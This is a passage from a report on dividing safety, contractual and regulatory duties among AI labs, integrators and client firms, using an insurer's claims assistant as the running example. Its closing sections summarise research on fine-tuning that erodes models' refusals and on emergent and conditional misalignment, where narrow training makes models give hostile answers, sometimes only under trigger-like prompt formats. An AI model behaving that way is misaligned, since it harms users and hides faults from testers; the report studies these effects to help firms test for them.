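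The integrator should normally pay to replace a model whose retirement date the lab had already published, since it chose the model and could have included the replacement in its price. The costs of an unexpected retirement are harder to allocate. The two firms might share them, or agree a fixed price for each retest when they sign the contract. If the system was fine-tuned, the integrator must also train the replacement as well as retest it, and the lab may no longer sell fine-tuning.

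Changes made by the firms themselves can also go uncontrolled. If an employee of the insurer edits the prompt, the integrator may argue that its warranty no longer applies. Without a version history, nobody can show which edit came before the first wrongful refusal. The firms can avoid this dispute by recording who made each edit and testing the edited assistant on a fixed set of insurance claims before the edit goes live.

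Changes to the documents a model reads are easy to overlook. If an insurer's assistant searches the company's policy manual, a clerk who uploads a new edition changes how the assistant decides claims. The claims department would see the upload as routine work, and the integrator might not hear of it. A change-control clause limited to "software" would not cover the upload, so the clause should cover anything the model reads.

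### Inspecting the work and passing duties along the chain

Audit rights let a client inspect a supplier's records and work instead of relying on its progress reports. IBM used its audit rights over Innovation Group in 2016. In 2017 it also used its step-in rights, which let a customer take over a failing supplier's work. Neither rescued the project, and by April 2017 IBM expected the first part of the motor release in September 2018, about two years late.

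CISGIL also supervised its own advisers poorly. Its interim chief information officer was a shareholder and director of a consultancy that supplied many of the project's staff. An internal review in 2018 criticised CISGIL's reliance on those consultants and found that the company could not independently check their invoices. O'Farrell said that CISGIL had not shown that the consultancy's fees were reasonable costs of IBM's termination, because nobody had audited them. A client that hires outsiders to check its integrator's AI system needs at least one employee who can understand and challenge what they report.

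An AI audit clause should give the client access to every version of the prompt, the training examples, the test results and the logs of what the assistant read, wrote and did. Access to the model's weights would add little even if the lab allowed it. The integrator cannot grant the client a right to inspect the lab unless the integrator has that right itself. This may be a problem for banks and insurers, whose supervisors have their own rules on outsourcing.

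Step-in rights also need preparation, because without it the client may be unable to run the system even though the contract allows it. The client needs its own account with the lab or a cloud host, and copies of the prompt, examples and tests. It should also find out early whether a fine-tuned model can be moved to its account.

Flow-down clauses apply duties from one contract to the next firm in the chain. IBM agreed that using subcontractors would not relieve it of any obligation, and accepted liability for what they did or failed to do. O'Farrell observed that IBM's complaints to Innovation Group set out the same breaches that CISGIL later alleged against IBM. Even if those complaints were correct, IBM could still be liable for its supplier's failures.

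An AI integrator will resist a clause that makes it answer for the lab. It would be taking on every fault in the model, while the lab's terms would normally limit what it could recover from the lab to a year's fees. It will probably want the contract to describe the model as a third-party product for which it accepts no responsibility. Neither the integrator nor the lab would then answer to the client for the model's accuracy. A fairer compromise would make the integrator responsible for choosing the model, testing it and continuing to use it. The integrator would pay, for example, if the model misread medical notes in a way that the agreed test would have revealed.

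The integrator also has to pass duties from the lab on to the client. If the integrator holds the Claude account, the client contract should require the insurer to provide enough trained staff to review proposed refusals, give them time to open the file, and record their decisions. The integrator will want that record if Anthropic suspects a breach.

If the insurer holds the account, the integrator owes the duty to the insurer instead. IBM promised not to put CISGIL in breach of third-party contracts that IBM used in its work, provided CISGIL supplied copies. A similar clause would require the integrator to keep its system within the lab's terms, but only if the insurer had sent it those terms. The insurer should also send each update.

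### Which losses the contract covers

Besides capping liability, a contract can use an exclusion clause to rule out certain kinds of loss. CISGIL claimed £128 million for money it had wasted on the project. The contract excluded "loss of profit, revenue, savings", and the parties disagreed about whether this wording covered wasted spending.

At trial, O'Farrell held that the clause excluded the claim for wasted spending. A company pays for a new system because it expects to earn or save at least as much as it spends, and English law presumes that it would have done so. In her view, a claim for the spending was therefore another way of measuring the lost profits, revenue and savings that the clause excluded. She distinguished an earlier case in which the court had let a hospital trust claim wasted costs despite an exclusion of lost profits, because the trust had not been seeking a financial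 gain.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2022, by which time CISGIL had become Soteria Insurance. Radcliffe's *Resolving Exclusion Confusion* summarises the court's reasoning that the presumption explains why a claimant can recover wasted spending, but does not turn the claim into one for lost profits. Addleshaw Goddard's *Court of Appeal awards Soteria significant damages* reports that the judgment debt rose from about £13 million to about £80.5 million, before interest and costs.

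A liability cap appears to have set the final figure. The contract limited IBM's liability for the implementation work to 150% of the charges, a limit IBM calculated as £83.5 million. Subtracting IBM's unpaid invoice leaves about £80.6 million. At trial, IBM argued that a different cap of £15.7 million applied to the termination, while CISGIL wanted to add the two caps together. Parties who agree to more than one cap should specify which applies to which failure.

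Mondaq's *Court of Appeal finds claim for wasted expenditure not excluded by clause* advises firms that want to exclude wasted spending to say so expressly. The parties to an AI contract should be equally explicit about the losses that a misbehaving assistant is likely to cause. For the insurer, these include the cost of reopening refused claims, hiring temporary staff to handle them, compensating policyholders and rebuilding the system. If the contract doesn't mention these losses, the firms may spend years arguing about whether they are "indirect".

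A cap based on fees also suits AI projects badly. IBM's fees were large because the work was large, but an integrator might charge a modest price for a claims assistant that takes a few months to build and then decides thousands of claims a week. The insurer has good reason to ask for a cap based on the value of those claims, but the integrator would have to cover any liability under that cap beyond what the lab owes it.

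### Exceptions to the cap and the Clorox help desk

Contracts often remove the liability cap for especially serious failures, and the dispute between Clorox and Cognizant shows how much such an exception can be worth. Clorox, the American bleach maker, had outsourced its employee help desk to Cognizant, an IT services company, and sued it in July 2025 over a cyberattack two years earlier. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes call transcripts, included in the lawsuit, in which help-desk staff appear to reset passwords for a hacker without checking who was calling. Clorox put its damages at $380 million, about $50 million for remedial work and the rest for its inability to ship products.

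Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it had performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The dispute is partly about whether verifying a caller counts as help desk work or cybersecurity. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing*, the complaint alleges that the firms had a working arrangement for passing new procedures from Clorox to Cognizant. If they did, Clorox can argue that Cognizant knew what it was supposed to do.

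Clorox's 2013 contract with Cognizant capped damages but made exceptions for gross negligence and for duties relating to data. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* reports that the court refused to strike out the claim for about $380 million at an early stage and treated the handling of passwords and login checks as critical security work. In March 2026 the judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue (Atkins 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). These rulings determined what Clorox may try to prove and did not establish that Cognizant was grossly negligent.

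The law can add exceptions to a contract's liability limits even if the parties left them out. Myers explains that in California no contract can limit liability for intentional wrongs, however sophisticated the parties, and that the state's Supreme Court had earlier ruled similarly on gross negligence. Cognizant's *Commitments and Contingencies*, from an annual report filed in February 2026, warns investors that the company's contractual limits may not be enforceable in every case.

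An AI agent could now do the help desk's job, and a hacker could ask it for a password too. A court could hardly call the model grossly negligent, so a client in Clorox's position would have to show that a firm was. The client would have a strong case if the integrator had let the agent reset passwords without an identity check. The case would be weaker if the integrator had built a sensible check and the model had skipped it once in ten thousand calls. Clients can reduce this uncertainty by listing in the contract the conduct that removes the liability cap, such as releasing an untested version, ignoring a reported fault or giving an agent more access than the client approved.

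Integrators' indemnities may help less than clients expect. Cognizant tells investors that it generally pays only if the client makes a claim and hands over full control of the defence and any settlement. A client that is an insurer may be reluctant to let the integrator's lawyers decide how to treat its policyholders. Cognizant also says that it has not made material payments under such indemnities in the past.

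### When the adviser uses the model to do its own work

Deloitte's Australian firm gave a refund in a dispute where the client had supplied the AI. In July 2025 it delivered a A$440,000 (about US$290,000) report to the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, about the IT behind automated welfare penalties. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes alleged AI-generated errors in the report, including references to non-existent academic work. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication, and a welfare researcher noticed them afterwards.

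Willison's *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (2025) reports that Deloitte corrected the citations in a version dated 26 September. People Matters' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI-generated report errors* notes that the new version also disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud, under a licence held by the department. According to press reports collected in Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*, the model ran in the department's own cloud environment, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

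Deloitte did not tell reporters whether AI had caused the errors, and the department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed (Newsday, 2025). The refund is still useful evidence about responsibility, because Deloitte gave up part of its fee for a report it wrote, even though the department had supplied the model. A client that gives its adviser access to a model does not agree to check everything the adviser produces with it.

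The original version did not disclose the use of AI. A contract could require the adviser to disclose it before delivery and to name the person who checked each source. If outsiders will rely on the work, the contract should also provide more than a refund. Repaying a final instalment may be enough when a report is flawed, but it would not help a policyholder whose valid claim an assistant had refused.

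### A lead firm for each task

The table assigns each safety task to the firm with the best mix of knowledge and power to carry it out. The other firm will usually have to help, and the contract should specify how. Some assignments depend on the kind of customisation, mainly because the integrator tends to control fine-tuning while the client keeps changing its own documents and business rules.

| Safety task | Lead firm | Where the kind of customisation matters |
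|---|---|---|
| Defining a valid claim and the errors to tolerate | Client firm | The same for every kind |
| Checking what the model learns from or reads | Integrator for training examples, client firm for searchable documents | Examples stay fixed after training, while documents change in daily business |
| Approving edits to the system prompt | Integrator | The client firm can lead if it writes the prompt, unless the integrator has fine-tuned the model with that prompt |
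| Limiting what the assistant can do in company systems | Client firm | Most important for connected tools that can change records or send messages |
| Running the acceptance test | Integrator | Fine-tuning requires test claims that were not among the training examples |
| Deciding whether the system has passed | Client firm | The same for every kind |
| Reading the lab's notices and rule changes | Account holder | A fine-tuned model also depends on the retirement date of the model beneath it |
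| Retesting after the lab changes or retires a model | Integrator | A fine-tuned system needs a new training run first, if one is still on sale |
| Reviewing proposed refusals | Client firm | Fixed rules that leave the model no judgement may need no review |
| Rechecking a sample of live decisions | Client firm | The integrator should lead on filters, since the client's staff may never see a blocked request |
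| Switching the system off | Client firm | A bad prompt edit is quick to reverse, but a faulty fine-tuned model needs a tested replacement or staff to take over |

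## Working out each firm's duties under regulation

The insurer and the integrator can divide the safety tasks however they like, but a regulator that investigates wrongful refusals will use its own definitions to decide which firm owed which duty. The EU's definitions are the most detailed. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American lab, an Indian integrator and a German insurer therefore all have to work out their roles.

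Regulators can fine firms under the Act and order them to change their systems. Policyholders who want compensation have to rely on other laws, such as the EU Product Liability Directive.

### Finding a firm's role under the AI Act

The Act separates general-purpose models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, from the AI systems that firms build on them, such as the claims assistant. A firm can find its role by answering five questions.

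1. Has it trained a general-purpose model, or had one trained, and put it on the EU market under its own name? If so, it is a model provider.
2. Has it developed an AI system, or had one developed, and sold it or put it to use under its own name? If so, it is a system provider.
3. Does it use the system in its professional work? If so, it is a deployer.
4. Does it only pass on a finished system that another firm provides? If so, it is normally a distributor, which mainly has to check that a high-risk system comes with the right paperwork.
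5. Is the system high-risk, or would the firm's own changes make it high-risk? If so, Article 25 may make the firm the provider even if it answered no to question 2.

A firm can hold several roles at once, and question 2 is hard to answer when a client orders a custom system. An integrator that sells the same claims assistant to five insurers under its own brand is clearly the provider. But if one insurer commissions an assistant and launches it under the insurer's name, the insurer has "had one developed" and is probably both provider and deployer. The integrator might then hold neither role, even though it wrote the prompt and chose the training examples. The two firms should agree whose name the system will carry before they sign, because that choice affects which of them has the provider's legal duties.

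The roles carry very different duties. The European Commission requires model providers to document their models, give downstream firms the information they need to build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

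The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign competent people to oversee it. If the system isn't high-risk, most of these duties don't apply to either firm.

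### Whether a claims assistant is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its use. Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026) quotes the entry on insurance, which covers systems for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance. The entry does not mention claims, so a private insurer's assistant that only decides claims is probably outside the high-risk rules, although a wrongful refusal could harm a patient more than an inflated premium.

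The answer would change if the insurer ran a public health scheme for the state, because Annex III separately covers systems that grant or reduce essential public benefits on an authority's behalf. It would also change if the assistant's output were used in setting premiums.

Guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk is not binding. The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, which discuss life, health, motor and home insurance among other products, according to Lehtmets (2026). Writing for European actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, Hadjistyllis (2026) expected the guidelines to decide whether life and health pricing models fall under the Act. But the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

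In most cases nobody outside the firm checks the classification before launch. A provider may conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk if it documents its reasons and registers the system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, national authorities can ask to see that assessment, but the provider does not need their approval. Within Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, so the provider of a health-insurance pricing tool, for example, assesses its own compliance.

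### How Article 25 moves the provider's duties

Under Article 25, a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system that another firm built. This happens if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a software company sells a tool for pricing health policies. An integrator that relabels the tool becomes its provider, though in this case the Act lets the firms allocate the duties differently by contract. An integrator that fine-tunes the tool on one insurer's policies also becomes the provider if the software company didn't plan for that change in its original assessment and the change affects the tool's compliance or purpose. The integrator can reduce this risk by asking the software company to include client fine-tuning in the assessment.

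A client firm can change a system's purpose without meaning to. The claims assistant might write a note on each policyholder's likely future treatment to help handlers plan their work. If the pricing department started using those notes to set renewal premiums, the insurer would have turned a claims tool into a high-risk pricing tool. It would then owe a provider's duties for a system it did not design, and the integrator might not know about the change.

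The Omnibus strengthened the new provider's right to get help from the original provider. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. However, Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that these obligations do not apply if the original provider expressly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the sales terms could therefore leave the new provider with all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents.

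A separate rule on suppliers covers the lab. The provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or component for it, setting out the information and technical access the provider will get. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if their developers release them openly. An integrator that accepted a lab's standard terms online should check whether those terms meet this requirement. The Omnibus made breaches of the cooperation and supplier rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

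### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. It postponed those rules, including Article 25, but left other duties in place.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine model providers, and most transparency duties |
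| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

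White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) warns that most of the transparency duties were not delayed. The provider of a claims assistant that chats with policyholders must already make sure they know they are dealing with AI, whether or not the system is high-risk.

For private firms, high-risk systems launched before the rules apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives an integrator a reason to launch a pricing tool before December 2027 and then leave it unchanged. But if the lab retires the underlying model, the integrator may have to replace it, and a regulator could well call the replacement a significant change. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. The European Commission has planned guidelines on substantial modification and separate ones on responsibilities along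 the AI value chain.

### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

Fine-tuning changes the model as well as the system around it, so an integrator could in principle become a model provider like the lab. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines limited this to modifications that use more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that this figure is an "indicative criterion" for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

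A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, so the modifier also takes on the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

Labs often keep secret how much computation they use in training, so the guidelines give fallback thresholds for a modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the original amount. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

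A rough calculation shows how far ordinary fine-tuning is from these figures. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of them run the model on the token, and four work out how to adjust the parameter. Suppose the integrator fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, equivalent to 200,000 claim letters of 500 tokens each:

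6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

One third of 10^25 is some 55,000 times what the job would use, and the integrator would need about 11 billion letters to reach it. Even the lower fallback figure is over 500 times what the job would use.

Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications add up, and advises firms to keep a running total. The answer hardly matters for an integrator of this size, which could repeat the whole job every day for 150 years before the total crossed the higher threshold.

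### Whether computation is the right test

Critics such as Leyi Zhang object that computation is a poor proxy for how much fine-tuning changes a model, because fine-tuning can reshape a model's behaviour with little computation. Experiments in which small fine-tunes had large effects support this objection. In the insurer's case, fine-tuning on outdated claim letters could have such an effect with less than one fifty-thousandth of the computation set as the threshold.

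Orrick also finds nothing in the Act or the guidelines on who must update a model's documentation after a modification below the threshold. It infers that the original provider remains responsible, though perhaps not if the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act does not oblige the modifier to report its changes to the original provider, so Orrick advises labs to require reports and audit rights by contract. A lab that runs the fine-tuning on its own platform at least has the training examples, but the developer of a model with downloadable weights may never learn that a modified version exists.

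Supporters of a high threshold reply that the duties on systems apply however little computation a firm uses, and that a lower threshold would make many small firms model providers. The Commission also cites the burden on developers as a reason for a high threshold. This concern is fair for model documentation, since nobody would benefit from a long file from every firm that trained a model to write in its house style.

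The argument about system duties is weaker, because most of those duties apply only to high-risk systems. If the claims assistant falls outside Annex III, the AI Act does not require its integrator to do a risk assessment or an accuracy test, even if the integrator fine-tunes it on faulty letters. A test based on changed behaviour would catch more of these cases, but regulators would have to decide which behaviour to measure for each use. A firm would also learn the result of a behavioural test only after training, whereas it can calculate how much computation it will use before training starts.

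### The case for a separate integrator role

The Act's main duties fall on providers and deployers, so an integrator takes them on only if it counts as one or the other. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants lawmakers to recognise integrators as a separate category. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* bases the argument on what each company knows. The developer knows how it trained the model but not how others use it. The integrator knows what it changed, but usually cannot directly see the original training or the system in use. The deployer sees the outputs and complaints but usually did not take part in the training.

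Many business software companies build other firms' models into their products, so the industry would benefit from a role with lighter duties than a developer's. Still, BSA is right that an integrator cannot document data it has never seen. The claim that integrators know little about later use fits a vendor that sells one meeting-notes app to thousands of customers, but it fits the claims assistant badly because the integrator built it around one insurer's letters and database.

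A separate role for integrators could also add duties where the EU now has none. If the assistant carries the insurer's name, the AI Act may not cover the integrator at all. A duty to record and test its own changes would close that gap.

### Developers and deployers in American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so the division of duties depends on the state. Texas law has used the terms "developer" and "deployer" since January 2026, mostly to ban systems built or used with the intent to cause specified harms, and Colorado is about to go further.

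Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in federal court on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the challenge on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel (2026). Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Colorado then replaced the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new statute's starting date, unless xAI's case delays it.

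The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. It defines a developer as anyone who makes or sells such a tool, builds a component meant for one, or modifies other technology so that it becomes one. An integrator would normally qualify, and so would a reseller of the finished tool. A lab that supplies a component is not a developer if it does not actually know that someone has built the component into such a tool. A developer can also lose that status when an unaffiliated firm changes the tool's intended use, but this exception would not apply to a lab whose own services company made the change.

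Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations, the kinds of training data and how to carry out human review. Developers must also notify deployers of updates likely to affect results, including changes to the model's parameters or default settings. Under that rule, an integrator that replaced a retired model with one that gave different results would have to tell the client.

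Deployers must tell consumers that they use the technology. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain the tool's role and how the consumer can correct wrong data and request a human review. They must provide that review where "commercially reasonable". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law on consumer credit reports.

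In a discrimination case in Colorado, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to their conduct. A contract clause that makes one pay for the other's own discrimination is generally void, so a lab or integrator that counts as a developer could not rely on a broad customer indemnity in such a case.

Enforcement is likely to be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the firm 60 days to fix it before acting. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the financial year in which the law takes effect, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an employee.

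Most of this would not affect the claims assistant anyway. The statute explicitly covers claims decisions, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms and unfair discrimination. Its disclosure duties also do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, or to contractors that handle patient data for them. HIPAA covers health insurers, so the exemption should extend to the integrator. The insurer would still owe patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

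Insurance law can be stricter. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make a health insurer's decisions about medical necessity. Under the same law, AI may not deny care as medically unnecessary. The duty falls on the insurer and on contractors that review treatment on its behalf.

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could still change firms' duties. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so a firm that ignored Colorado's deadline because of the order would be taking a considerable risk.

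### Why financial supervisors look to the regulated firm

Supervisors of banks and insurers have long held regulated firms responsible for work they outsource, so they can act without first deciding who counts as a provider.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank or insurer remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations when it buys technology services. It must keep a register of its suppliers, assess the risks of long subcontracting chains and plan how to leave a supplier. Its contracts for important functions must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier.

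A claims department is likely to count as an important function. The insurer would then need audit rights over the integrator and clear information about the lab whose model the integrator customises. It may struggle to get that information from a lab that offers the same terms to everyone. EU authorities can also directly supervise suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the integrators Accenture and Capgemini. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

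UK regulators applied this principle to the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which failed at once and left many of them unable to use their accounts properly. TSB had outsourced the work to SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, and SABIS relied on dozens of subcontractors. In December 2022 the UK's two main financial regulators fined TSB £48.65 million for failures that included its management of outsourcing. TSB had also paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. In 2023 one of the regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank supervised SABIS properly.

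The regulators did not fine SABIS, TSB's supplier. They criticised TSB partly for relying on SABIS's assurances of readiness without checking them well enough. An insurer that accepts an integrator's accuracy figure without testing it is doing much the same. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, which suggests that a firm needs to check its supplier's work even when the two share an owner.

This approach also covers AI that the AI Act largely does not regulate. In August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on insurers' use of AI that is neither banned nor high-risk. Under the opinion, insurers remain responsible for systems they buy from others. But a supervisor can put pressure on the integrator and the lab only through the insurer's contracts, and a small insurer may have little power to change either company's behaviour.

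### The three firms in the insurer's case

The table assumes a private insurer, an assistant that only decides claims, and fine-tuning of the size calculated above. The Colorado column shows how the roles would differ if the insurer operated there instead of in the EU.

| Firm | EU AI Act | Colorado from January 2027 | EU financial supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Model provider | Developer only if it knowingly supplies a component for claims decisions | Supplier, supervised directly only if designated as critical |
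| Integrator | System provider if the assistant carries its name, otherwise possibly neither provider nor deployer | Developer, but exempt from the disclosure duties as a contractor handling patient data | Supplier that the insurer must assess and be able to audit |
| Insurer | Deployer, and also system provider if it commissioned the assistant under its own name | Deployer, but largely exempt | Fully responsible for the outsourced work |

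The lab's position would change if the OpenAI Deployment Company built the assistant. OpenAI controls that company, so the two would probably count as one undertaking under the AI Act. The Omnibus puts systems built by a model provider's own group under the Commission's AI Office, except in some sectors with their own supervisors. National authorities supervise independent integrators. The insurer would stay under national supervision in either case, so the AI Office could investigate the company that built the assistant while a national authority investigated the insurer over the same wrongful refusals.

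## Testing what the customisation changed

To find out whose work caused the wrongful refusals, somebody has to run the assistant with and without each part the firms added. The lab's safety tests cannot show this, because the lab ran them before the integrator wrote the prompt, trained the model on the claim letters or connected the database.

OpenAI checks fine-tuned models, but none of its safety categories covers wrongly refusing a claim. Microsoft also screens the training data and fails the fine-tuning job if it finds content such as hate or violence above a set severity, but a polite letter refusing a valid claim would pass.

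A pass may not be repeatable, either. In the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's evaluation, although the same data and settings had previously produced a model that passed. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, which suggests the cause was on OpenAI's side.

### What harmless training data can undo

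Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They tested it with 330 harmful requests, based on uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After the training, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing 500 examples of safe answers into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%.

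Policyholders rarely ask an insurer for help with a crime, so these figures are a poor guide to wrongful refusals. They matter because the customer had no reason to expect safety to change.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council later tested 150 saved versions of two small models (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). Fine-tuning on harmless data made both models substantially more willing to fulfil harmful requests, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training.

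In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the same group (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) then trained models for tasks with checkable answers, such as school maths, and judged safety alongside accuracy. Safety usually fell early in training and then recovered. By the end, when accuracy was generally highest, their two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Some of the bad safety scores were false alarms. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of those answers unsafe.

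The subject of the training data is not enough to tell whether customisation made a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were built from, and reports consistently better safety in one family and worse safety in three others. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data affects safety unevenly across languages, so an insurer whose customers write in Polish and Turkish should test in both.

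Researchers have also changed the training method. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning that preserves the internal patterns behind a model's refusals, and reports benefits after training on maths, medical and general data. An integrator can use such a method if it holds the model's weights, but not if it can only tune the model through a lab's standard service.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

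In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, the model gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked out afterwards as interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

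*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. One copy of each model was trained on insecure code and another on secure code, and both then completed 240 sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person. Comparing the copies separates the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, so a firm that tests its training data on a small, cheap model could miss a problem that appears in a large one.

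The misbehaviour usually came late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein note that closed services such as OpenAI's do not give customers the intermediate versions needed for this. They instead trained GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

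Stopping training early worked much less well when the bad examples were close to the behaviour being tested. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models did worse on the sentence test, and none could avoid this while keeping 90% of its task performance. The insurer has the same kind of problem. If the assistant learns from the old letters to refuse too many claims, the strictness is part of the task, and a shorter training run would mostly produce a less fluent assistant with the same fault.

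Other work disagrees about how robust the effect is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered roughly halved that rate. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the behaviour highly sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers evened out the length of the answers. The cause is still in dispute, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which different judges gave identical answers substantially different scores.

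The most useful of these studies for an integrator shows that some remedies only appear to work. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code in the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for each answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%. Models could still misbehave after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, again when the prompt resembled the original training data.

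None of these experiments used out-of-date insurance letters, and an honest mistake in a letter is very different from deliberately unsafe code. Still, the insurer's assistant could have a similar hidden condition. It might apply a dropped rule only to claims laid out like the old forms, and a test using newly written claims would miss this. The tests should therefore include real claims in their original layout and use the system prompt that the assistant will have in service.

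### How a system prompt changes the treatment of people

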